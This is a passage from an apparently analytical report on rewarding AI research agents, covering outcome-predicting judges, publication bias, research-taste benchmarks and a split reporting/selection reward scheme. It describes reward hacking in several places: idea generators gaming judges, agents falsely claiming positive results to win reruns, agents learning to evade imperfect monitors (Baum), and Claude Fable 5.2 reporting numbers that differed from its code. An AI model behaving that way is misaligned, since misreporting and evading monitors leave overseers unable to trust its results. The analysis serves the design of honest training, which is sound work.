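A judge can also learn from measured performance. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a system that reads a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, then predicts which idea will do better on most of a set of benchmarks. They collected 6,000 training pairs and 1,585 test pairs from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper's results, which makes differences in experimental conditions less likely to decide the winner. The system searches for related papers, summarises them and passes the summaries to a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the training pairs.

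It was right 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without this training was close to chance. On 45 pairs about language models, it got 29 right (64.4%), compared with 22 (48.9%) for the majority vote of five experts. With so few pairs, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

A judge could do well on pairs of ideas from published papers by picking the newer one, because authors usually compare their own new method with older ones and have less reason to write a paper if the new method loses. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea also made little difference to accuracy.

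They then had a language model suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was 81.3% accurate when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% accurate when it pointed to the wrong one. The system somewhat favoured complex and specialised ideas.

Wen and colleagues' most useful test for a research agent used unpublished ideas. Expert researchers had already carried out these ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each, and some of the ideas had turned out worse than the standard method. The system picked the winner in 63.6% of 33 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so this could be luck. A rule that always chose the standard method might also beat 50% if most of the new ideas failed. Wen and colleagues propose using their system as a reward for idea generators, but they did not train one.

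*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. A small model trained on these pairs reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The system makes a separate prediction for each benchmark rather than treating an idea as a general success or failure. But methods that disappoint their inventors seldom reach a leaderboard, so these data have the same gap.

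### Choosing which experiments to run

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, put a language model judge inside a working research agent. The agent tries to solve a machine learning task by repeatedly editing its best program so far. At each step it writes 15 candidate programs and runs only the one that wins a knockout tournament. The judge decides each match after reading the plans, the code and the scores of earlier attempts.

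This judge has frozen weights and was not trained on past outcomes. It learns about the task only from the earlier attempts in its context. In a second version, the judge decides after an agent has spent up to five minutes on small pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data or for fewer rounds.

The team tested both versions on 20 tasks, with ten 24-hour runs per task. A score of 0 matches the worst agent on a task and 1 matches the best published result.

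| How the agent chose among candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the candidates | 0.711 |
| A model read them and used pilot results | 0.729 |
| The team ran every candidate and kept the best | 0.748 |

The team got the figure of 0.748 by running every candidate and counting only the winner's running time against the 24 hours. This is too slow to do in practice, but it gives a ceiling for choosing the best immediate step. Reading the candidates closed about 42% of the gap between random choice and this ceiling, and adding pilots closed about 70%. Both versions reached the random agent's final score in roughly 15 hours.

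Individual runs varied a lot around these averages. A run with either version beat a run without one about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals barely excluded 50%.

In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of past candidates, single models that only read the candidates chose correctly 65–67% of the time. Five minutes of pilots raised this to 78.5% and four hours raised it to 84.0%, so the short pilots provided most of the improvement. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got 61.5% on a similar task by giving a model a report on the data instead of pilot results (*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*).

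Because a separate agent runs the pilots, the research agent cannot exaggerate their results. If developers used the judge's choices as a reward, the research agent could still learn to propose changes that look good after five minutes but whose benefits fade later. Foster and colleagues did not train the research agent, so their experiment does not show whether this would happen.

The table compares what each kind of judge treats as worth testing.

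| What the judge predicts | What it is likely to favour | Evidence from running ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Popular topics and strong claims | None |
| Journal tier | Established approaches and publishable results | None |
| The better of two published ideas | Ideas that resemble published successes | 33 comparisons of unpublished ideas |
| The best next program for an agent | Gains on a benchmark | Every chosen program |

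A benchmark gain is the easiest of these to check, but much of science doesn't produce one. The agent would get no credit on any of its tasks for finding out why a method works, or for showing that a popular one doesn't.

### How publication bias enters the scores

Suppose a hypothesis has probability $p$ of giving a positive result, and journals publish every positive result but only a fraction $s$ of null results. Among published studies of such hypotheses, the share with positive results is

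$$\tilde p=\frac{p}{p+s(1-p)}$$

A judge that learns success rates from publications learns $\tilde p$ instead of $p$. If positive studies are four times as likely to be published, $s$ is 0.25. The type A hypotheses in the earlier worked example give positive results 42.5% of the time, but 74.7% of published studies of them would be positive. For type B, the long shots, the positive share rises from 12.5% to 36.4%.

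The published rates overstate the chance of success for both types, and by a larger factor for type B. Type A still ranks higher if the judge considers only the chance of success, but the distortion matters when the judge multiplies that chance by importance. To earn a higher score than a type A hypothesis, a type B one has to be 3.4 times as important under the true rates but only 2.1 times as important under the published rates. If journals published only 3% of null results, the ratio would fall to 1.2, and the agent would spend much of its time on unlikely hypotheses that the judge had overrated.

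Citations can push the agent the other way, towards results that everyone expects. If a positive result brings $c_+$ citations on average and a null brings $c_0$, the expected number for a hypothesis is

$$C=p\,c_++(1-p)\,c_0$$

When $c_+$ is larger than $c_0$, a judge trained on citations scores a hypothesis higher when it is more likely to succeed, all else being equal. O'Mahony found that papers with more positive results received more citations, which suggests that $c_+$ is usually larger than $c_0$.

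The data-cleaning step that laboratories already use has a 90% chance of helping. Testing it was worth about 0.3 to them, all of it from the possibility of a null result. A second step with the same costs and benefits but a 99% chance of helping would still have about a 95% chance after a null result, so the laboratories would keep using it and the test would be worth nothing to them. But if positive results bring 20 citations and null results bring 5, testing the second step has the higher expected citation count, 16.9 against 15.9 for the first.

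An agent rewarded by this judge has no reason to lie about either test, but it would still learn to prefer the one more likely to give a positive result. The bias toward positive results would then return in the agent's choice of hypothesis.

### Learning to write appealing proposals

A judge's score can be split into the real value of an idea and the judge's error:

$$J(h)=V(h)+E(h)$$

When a judge chooses from a fixed set of ideas, some error is tolerable. If values and scores both follow a bell curve, a judge that picks the better of two random ideas 77% of the time has scores that correlate with value at about 0.75. The idea it scores highest out of 15 will on average be 1.3 standard deviations better than a random one, compared with 1.7 for a perfect judge. If the judge picks the better of two ideas only 63.6% of the time, the gain is still about 0.7 standard deviations.

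Training is riskier because the agent can change what it writes. It gets the same reward for raising $E$ as for raising $V$, and a proposal's wording is usually easier to improve than its science. The judge's accuracy on old papers is weak evidence of how accurately it will rate proposals that a model has optimized for the judge's score.

Choosing ideas by their appeal can cause some of this trouble even without training. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model system that had generated thousands of ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. According to figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), before the ideas were carried out, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterward, the AI ideas lost their lead,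 scoring 4.13 against 4.78 for the human ideas, though this final difference was not statistically significant.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of research ideas, rewarding it when a judge decided that its idea matched the abstract of an accepted paper on the same question. The generator learned to write ideas that were too long, too vague or full of irrelevant detail, and it sometimes earned the reward without proposing a complete idea. The team tried more than 50 versions of the judge's instructions.

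On 177 examples labelled by experts, 15% of the ideas that a simple judge rewarded did not deserve the reward. A panel of models that debated each idea made no such mistakes. But the examples came from earlier training runs, and a generator trained against the panel may exploit weaknesses that these examples don't cover. Rewarding ideas for matching an accepted paper also gives no credit to good ideas that nobody has published.

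Developers can reduce the reward that generators get for empty persuasion. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains generators to suit the taste of individual researchers. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the judge sees it, and a separate quality check lowers the reward if the proposal presents expected outcomes as established results. That check would penalise the citation-trained generator for abstracts that report imaginary experiments. *DeepInnovator* (2026) uses one model to suggest improvements and a different one to decide whether the idea has improved.

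Gu and colleagues also found that tastes differ widely. A judge trained on one doctoral researcher's ratings correctly predicted which of two ideas that researcher preferred 80.0% of the time, compared with 45.8% for a judge trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings. An agent trained on a single judge may therefore learn that judge's quirks along with any preferences that are more widely shared.

The two doctoral researchers preferred the ideas from their own generators to those from GPT-4.1 in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, but these comparisons only test whether the ideas appeal to their intended readers. To find out whether training improves the ideas, developers would need to run a random sample of proposals at several points during training. If the judge's scores kept rising while the results stayed flat, the agent would be learning to get higher scores without proposing better ideas. Zou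 and colleagues, whose judge had learned from past outcomes, ran some of their trained models' ideas and found smaller gains than on their benchmark.

### What better training data would need

Registered studies could correct much of the publication bias if they recorded every outcome. The judge would read the question and plan as the researchers wrote them before the experiment, and would learn from whatever happened next. Each record would need:

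- the original hypothesis and plan, with later changes marked
- the size and uncertainty of the effect, including null results
- whether the positive controls worked
- studies that the researchers abandoned, with the reason
- the result of any independent rerun

Researchers may abandon a study when its early results look poor. A record that leaves out abandoned studies is still biased, even if it includes every finished one.

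There are not yet many such records from human science. Gong and colleagues used thousands of examples per field, while O'Mahony's comparison covered 170 registered reports across several fields. Until there are more, developers could give published null results extra weight. If journals publish a quarter as many nulls as they would without bias, each published null would count four times. But nobody knows the right weight for most topics, and weighting cannot make up for kinds of studies that journals never publish.

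Research agents could supply records much faster, since their software can log every run. Foster and colleagues built their 1,000 test pairs from the logs of earlier agents, which include programs that scored badly. They labelled each candidate by the best score that it or any later version achieved, so a slow start did not count against an idea that later succeeded. However, the earlier agents had spent more effort on programs that did well early, which gave those programs more chances to reach a high score. Even complete logs can therefore reflect how the experiments were chosen. Running some randomly chosen candidates would help, as would a public registry covering many agents and laboratories.

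A judge trained on complete outcomes would learn which hypotheses tend to be true, but not which ones matter. To learn that, it would also need records of what people did with the results, such as dropping a method or starting a new line of work. A judge trained on those decisions could credit a null result that ends a wasteful practice, even if few papers cite it.

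## How well AI models choose research questions today

An agent trained on a fully blind reward chooses hypotheses about as well as it did before, so the disadvantage of such a reward depends on how well the model has already learned to choose them from other training. Several groups measured this skill in the second half of 2026 and found that models did well at choosing experiments for a problem someone else had set, but less well at choosing the problem.

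### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

Jaffe and Sherburn released TasteVal, a benchmark of eight machine learning tasks, in October 2026. They keep the tasks secret so that models cannot train on them, but they published a similar task as an example. In the example, the model being tested has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on the selection makes as few prediction errors as possible.

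The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so the tested model's own programming skill should matter little. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single processor or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The model can see its validation scores during the attempt, but its final result comes from hidden test data.

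Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The comparison is based on computing time:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{computing time the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the model needs to reach it}}$$

The multiplier is 2 if the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its result is based on seven of the eight tasks because it refused one. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

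The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months and did not accelerate in the same way. Models have therefore become much faster at matching the experts, but their best solutions have improved more slowly.

The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

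### Taste or optimisation?

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well a model improves a known score. Each task has a clear metric and quick feedback, which most research problems lack. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they don't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

A model classified 540 of the solutions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, while others combined published methods or changed the structure of one. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The human solutions didn't either, which suggests that the experts were also mostly optimising on these tasks.

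In another test, the team hid the metric and the validation data for four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the metric, so the lower multipliers probably understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions. Still, the drops suggest that much of the models' efficiency comes from having a score to optimize.

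### Judging other people's proposals

AI safety research offers few such scores, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the preferences of experienced researchers instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a problem a researcher might want to solve. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt. They discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

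The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs. To estimate human performance, they compared each preference with scores from researchers who had not been part of the same discussion, and found 77% agreement. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferences 60% of the time. The others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

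Models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same prompt. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

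Models can also overrate research proposals. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine learning proposals from conference submissions that reviewers had scored for soundness. They tested 12 leading models and found a widespread bias towards optimism, which would make such models poor at screening out flawed studies before they start.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, from November 2026, gave models a description of a real project, its results so far and two possible next steps. The project's authors had suggested one of the steps, and the other came from a similar paper. The study showed eight models 80 pairs of steps from 19 papers, with each pair in both orders. Each model picked the authors' suggestion in both orders for between 45.0% and 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

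Ten people tried 23 of the pairs, seeing each in only one order, and picked the authors' suggestion 61.1% of the time. The models scored between 55% and 76% when each order was counted separately. The comparison is rough because the people saw fewer pairs and six of them had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. A simple rule that picked whichever step was closer in meaning to the project description would have scored 80%, so agreeing with the authors may require little taste.

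### Proposing new questions

*IdeaTaste*, also from November 2026, examined what models propose when they have more freedom. The researchers gave six models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers that people published in the same fields in 2026. Human papers rarely share an idea either, so the researchers used the similarity among the 2026 papers as a baseline. The proposals' similarity to those papers was about 26% of the baseline for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

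The study concludes that models find the directions people work on but seldom arrive at the same approaches. In one field, when the researchers assigned topics and let agents see one another's proposals, the agents covered most of the tasks and methods that people used, but only about half of the task-method combinations. The detailed comparison of ideas supports the conclusion less clearly. Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level on problems, motivations, approaches and plans. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched almost no approaches or plans, but it also reached only 4–18% of the human level on problems.

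Eleven reviewers also rated 192 papers and proposals without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 58 for presentation and the papers 63. The gap was much wider for expected success, where the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. None of the six models was among the strongest available in November 2026, so the best models might do better.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' ideas cover a narrower range than people's. Across model families and scientific fields, too many of the models' ideas combined or synthesised existing work.

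*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, which tests question choice and study design separately by comparing models' proposals with highly cited papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics. Hall and Myers gave 19 models summaries of 22 of the papers as examples of good taste and asked each model for 15 proposals. AI graders and doctoral students then compared a model's proposal with a condensed Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody knew the answer yet.

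GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all new models from January 2026 onward won more often than they lost. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some outside event or rule creates groups that researchers can fairly compare. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its design comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results. On the importance of the question, no OpenAI model won more than half, and only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder.

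This is a demanding standard because it compares the models with a selection of Snyder's successes, papers that were already highly cited. Winning half the time would be an excellent result for most political scientists.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a smaller study, found a similar pattern when agents chose their own questions and completed the research. Two AI models reviewed five of the resulting papers and gave them 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design.

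### Working on an open question

After choosing a question, researchers keep deciding which hypotheses to pursue as results come in. In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. The agents received the questions but had to choose their own hypotheses and methods.

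The team ran two of these evaluations with Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate allowance of computing for experiments. The authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They had no complaint about the initial hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas, but the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too easily. One author wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

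One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The authors published the reviews and logs so others could check their conclusions.

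### Why models do better on some tests than others

The table compares the main results.

| Study | What the model chose | What determined the score | Best result for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Experiments on a set problem | Measured performance | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |
| Hall and Myers, design | A way to answer its question | Graders' judgement | 93% of comparisons won |
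| Hall and Myers, question | A question in American politics | Graders' judgement | One model clearly above 50% |
| Baig and colleagues | The better of two proposals | Researchers' preferences | 60%, against 77% for people |
| *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* | A project's next step | The authors' own suggestions | 67.5% in both orders |
| *IdeaTaste* | New research ideas | Similarity to later papers | Less than half the human level |
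| *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* | Hypotheses and methods for a set question | The original authors' grades | 2 out of 6 |

Models generally look stronger when experimental results determine their scores than when people do. The exception is study design in political science, where graders rated models very highly.

A difference in training could explain much of this pattern. Baig and colleagues note that most efforts to automate research focus on fields with clear metrics, such as mathematics and software. Models can practise on such problems and learn from the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were among the best models at general agent tasks, yet they were close to chance at judging safety proposals. Model judges trained on citations or journal decisions get better at predicting them, so models can learn from human choices too.

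The political science designs complicate this explanation, because no experiment had scored them. However, researchers in that field largely agree on what makes a causal study convincing, and textbooks explain it, so a model may be able to learn good design from them. There are few comparable rules for deciding what is important. None of the studies varied how it trained its models, so they cannot show how much training matters.

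The human labels may also be too noisy for any model to score well. The safety researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. Of the disagreements they discussed, 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that the set-up gave the researchers enough resources to form a considered opinion.

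A simple model shows how much noise could matter. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two researchers each find it with probability $a$, making their mistakes independently. They agree with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 53% implies that $a$ is about 0.62, so a perfect judge would match one researcher's choice only 62% of the time. At 77% agreement, a perfect judge would match 87% of the choices, and a model that matched 60% would find the right answer about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, noise would explain most of a poor score on the unfiltered data, but only a little of Fable 5's shortfall on the final 92 pairs.

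Noise is a bigger concern in SnyderBench, where the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question is a meaningful target in their field. But random grading would put every model near 50%. If models consistently lose on questions, some of the graders must share a preference, although those could be the AI graders.

These benchmarks may also measure agreement with people more than quality. A model with unusual but excellent taste would do badly on them. The study of next steps avoids calling agreement "accuracy" because the alternative to the authors' suggestion was a real research plan and might have been the better choice.

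*IdeaTaste* shows that agreement with human ideas can be a poor guide to quality. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received the highest rating, 46.9, close to the 49.5 that the human papers received.

Reviewers gave proposals with no human counterpart an average of 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that matched a 2026 paper, so the unmatched ideas may not have been overlooked opportunities. But reviewers may share the tastes of the people who wrote the papers, and they correctly guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI. The only way to find out which ideas were better is to carry out a random sample of both kinds.

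All three explanations probably contribute. The low matching scores in *IdeaTaste* are weak evidence of poor taste because agreement so clearly failed to track quality. The shadow evaluations are harder to dismiss because the authors objected to specific failures, such as drawing broad conclusions from a few weak tests.

### What a result-blind reward would cost

The earlier worked example shows roughly how much value is lost when an agent chooses imperfectly. Type B hypotheses were worth 0.8 per study on average and type A 0.4. The best model score on the safety proposals was 60%. An agent that picked the better type that often would average 0.64 per study, 20% less than with perfect choices. At the human figure of 77%, the loss would be about 12%, and with random choices 25%.

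The loss can be larger when an agent has many options. In the earlier example of picking the best of 15 ideas, a judge that identifies the better of two ideas 60% of the time would gain about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 for a perfect judge.

Nobody has shown that these benchmark accuracy figures carry over to an agent's own choices. They are still a concern, because a result-blind reward can teach experimental design, which models are already good at, but a fully blind one does not teach them to choose questions, where they are weaker.

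In the shadow evaluations, both agents gave up early but reported their negative results honestly, so a reward based only on accurate reporting would have given them high scores. The grader would also need to check whether each test was strong enough to justify abandoning the hypothesis.

None of these studies compares result-blind with result-dependent training. They measure models already trained in other ways, so they show roughly where an agent would start, but not whether rewarding results would improve its choice of questions. The agents that converged on easy ideas under such a reward are a reason to doubt that it would. A direct test would train copies of one model under each reward, then have independent researchers test a random sample of the hypotheses each copy chose.

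## Separate rewards for the report and for the choice of hypothesis

A fully blind reward can teach an agent to report honestly, but not to choose better hypotheses. Developers could try to teach both by splitting the reward in two. The agent would earn a reporting reward for a complete and accurate account of what it did and found, and a selection reward for choosing a hypothesis worth testing. The selection reward can depend on whether the hypothesis turns out to be true, as long as the evidence doesn't come from the agent's own report.

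The full scheme is still a proposal. OpenAI and a smaller laboratory, Inherent, have tested systems that resemble parts of it.

### How the two rewards would work

Each study would go through five steps:

1. The agent writes down its hypothesis and plan, and software locks both.
2. The agent runs the experiment in software that records every run in a log the agent cannot edit.
3. The agent writes its report.
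4. A grader compares the report with the plan and the log, and sets the reporting reward.
5. A separate process, which never receives the report, scores the hypothesis and sets the selection reward.

The grader in step 4 would apply the same checks as in the research agent's version of a registered report, so a null result would earn the same reward as an equally well-reported positive one. The grader would also have to trace each number to the run it came from.

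The log is essential because a model's account of its own work can be convincing and wrong. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The model seemed so honest that the transcripts flagged as cheating looked at first like grader errors. On closer inspection, the numbers the model reported differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the differences changed what its solutions did. A grader that read only the model's account could not have noticed this. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

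For step 5, developers could use a judge that reads only the locked hypothesis and plan, or an independent rerun, in which a party the agent does not control repeats the experiment. A judge is cheaper, but it can only predict whether the hypothesis is true, while a rerun provides new evidence.

### The condition that makes it work

The scheme depends on one condition: nothing the agent writes in its report may change its selection reward. Let $h$ be the hypothesis, $D$ the log, $m$ the report and $Z$ the outside evidence about the hypothesis. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the selection reward, the total is

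$$R=R_{\text{report}}(m,D)+\lambda\,R_{\text{select}}(h,Z)$$

The condition holds if the report $m$ does not enter $R_{\text{select}}$ and cannot influence $Z$. Now suppose the agent replaces an honest report $m^*$ with a false one $m'$. The selection reward stays the same, so the agent's gain from misreporting is

$$R_{\text{report}}(m',D)-R_{\text{report}}(m^*,D)$$

This is negative whenever the grader gives the honest report a higher score, regardless of the importance of the hypothesis or the size of $\lambda$. Developers can therefore make the selection reward as large as they need without adding to the incentive to lie.

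The condition is easy to break by accident. The people who run the repeat experiment might read the report to decide which effect to look for, or a judge might learn from the agent's own reports of earlier studies. Even a small dependence on the agent's claims matters when the selection reward is large. Suppose a type B hypothesis, the long shot from the earlier example, is worth 10, and 5% of its selection reward depends on what the agent claims. A false claim of success then gains 0.5. If the grader catches half of all false claims, an accurate report has to be worth more than 1 to outweigh that gain.

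### Rerunning every study

In that example, type A hypotheses are true half the time and worth 1, while type B hypotheses are true one time in ten. Suppose an independent party repeats every study with the same 80% power and 5% false positive rate as before. The selection reward is the importance of the hypothesis if the rerun is positive, and zero otherwise. As with an honest agent in that example, the average reward is higher for type B, so the agent learns to prefer it. The agent gains nothing by reporting a null result as positive, because its claim affects neither whether the study is rerun nor what the rerun finds.

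But a rerun can also give a false positive, so the agent would still earn most from type C, the grand claims that are true one time in a thousand and worth 100.

Developers could require two positive reruns, or they could adjust the reward for the false positives they expect. If $w$ is the importance of the hypothesis, and $Y$ is 1 for a positive rerun and 0 for a null, the adjusted reward is

$$R_{\text{select}}=w\,\frac{Y-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{power}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

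For type B, a positive rerun now gives a reward of 12.67 and a null rerun gives −0.67. Averaged over many reruns, the reward equals its importance if the hypothesis is true and zero if it is false.

| Selection reward, with every study rerun | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, if one rerun is positive | 0.43 | 1.25 | 5.08 |
| Importance, if two reruns are both positive | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
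| Adjusted for false positives | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The adjustment works only if developers know the false positive rate accurately. If they assume 5% and it is really 6%, type C earns 1.43 on average and type B 1.12, so the agent would go back to grand claims. Requiring two positive reruns is more robust, because with the same error type C would earn 0.42 and type B 0.67, but it takes twice as much checking.

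Rerunning only a random sample of studies would take less work. Developers would draw the sample after the agent submits its reports, regardless of what it claimed, and would use only the sampled studies to update how it chooses hypotheses. The agent would still gain nothing by misreporting. It would need to complete more studies to learn the same amount, although pooling rewards over many studies might reduce the noise.

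### Rerunning only positive claims

Rerunning only the studies that the agent reports as positive would break the condition, because whether a rerun takes place would depend on the agent's report. Developers might prefer this approach because it would take only 12 or 13 reruns per 100 studies for an honest agent testing type B hypotheses.

Suppose the agent tests a type B hypothesis and gets a null result. The chance that the hypothesis is true falls from 10% to about 2.3%, so the chance that a rerun would be positive is

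$$0.023\times0.8+0.977\times0.05\approx0.067$$

If the agent reports the null honestly, its selection reward is zero. If it claims a positive result instead, it gets a rerun with a 6.7% chance of earning 10, an expected reward of about 0.67. Doing this after every null would raise its average selection reward for type B from 0.66 to 1.25.

A penalty for failed reruns can remove this gain. If $q$ is the chance of a positive rerun after a null, $w$ the reward and $c$ the penalty, a false claim loses on average when

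$$qw-(1-q)c<0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c>\frac{q}{1-q}\,w$$

For type B, the penalty has to be more than about 0.72.

The penalty also must not be too large, because even honestly reported positive results sometimes fail reruns, as they do 47% of the time for type B. If the penalty is too large, the agent can earn a higher selection reward by reporting a real positive result as a null. The table shows the range of penalties that works for each type.

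| Type | Chance of a positive rerun after a null | Smallest penalty that deters false claims | Largest penalty that keeps honest positives worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.0% | 0.22 | 3.1 |
| B | 6.7% | 0.72 | 11.3 |
| C | 5.0% | 5.3 | 6.6 |

A penalty of 1 would work for types A and B, but no single penalty works for all three types. Setting the penalty as a percentage of importance doesn't solve this, since type A needs at least 22% and type C at most 6.6%. A penalty too high for type C may do more good than harm, because it would steer the agent away from those hypotheses altogether.

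These figures assume that the agent ran a good experiment. If its test of a type B hypothesis had only 30% power, a null would be weaker evidence against the hypothesis. The chance of a positive rerun would rise to 10.7%, and the penalty would have to exceed about 1.2. Unless the grader also checks the power of the plan, an agent could run weak experiments and again gain reward by making false claims.

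Developers could save more by rerunning only some of the positive claims and trusting the rest, but this would require much larger penalties. For type B, the penalty would have to exceed about 11 if they reran half of the claims, and about 97 if they reran a tenth.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) studies a similar trade-off for safety rules. An agent earns a reward for completing a mission and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule still earns more on average, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle to get around. Baum adds that further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may later be too small. A research agent might similarly learn which false hypotheses tend to pass a rerun, even though clever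 wording can't change the rerun's result.

### Adding, gating or separating the rewards

Developers could combine the two rewards in at least three ways, all of them proposals. The simplest is to add them, as in the formula above. The agent then has the same reason to report accurately when its hypothesis fails as when it succeeds.

A drawback of adding the two rewards together is that the reporting reward can influence the agent's choice of hypothesis. Suppose 95% of the agent's reports on type A studies pass the check, but only 80% of its reports on type B studies do, because type B experiments are more complicated. If every study is rerun, the agent will prefer type A when a passing report is worth more than 5.5. A large reporting reward protects honesty but can push the agent towards simple studies.

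Developers could avoid this by having the agent write several reports from the same log and comparing them only with one another. The reporting reward would then adjust how the agent writes, and the selection reward would adjust how it chooses hypotheses. Separating the two rewards also reduces noise, because a lucky hypothesis would no longer reinforce the reporting habits that happened to accompany it.

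Another option is a gate, which pays the selection reward only if the report passes the check. A false report can then lose the agent its selection reward but can never increase it. But a gate deters lying least after a null result, when the agent is most tempted to lie. After a positive result on type B, the agent expects an average of 5.3 from the rerun, so it has a strong reason to pass the check. After a null it expects only 0.67, so it loses little if it fails the check. Developers could fix this by also paying separately for accurate reports.

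A gate also makes the grader's mistakes more damaging. If the grader wrongly fails one in five honest reports on type B studies, the agent loses an average of 0.25 of reward per study and may learn to avoid experiments that are hard to describe.

Developers could instead train two models. A proposer would choose hypotheses and receive the selection reward. A reporter would write the report from the locked plan and the log and receive only the reporting reward, so a positive result wouldn't increase its reward. A third model or a fixed coding agent could run the experiments so that the proposer couldn't tamper with them.

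However, a reporter that reads only the log may miss things the model doing the work would know. The log might show that the model excluded ten data points, but not that it did so after seeing an unwelcome result. The proposer could also write misleading notes in the plan to influence the reporter. Whether to use one model or two therefore depends partly on how much a model can reveal about its own work, which OpenAI has tested.

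### Rewarding a second output for honesty

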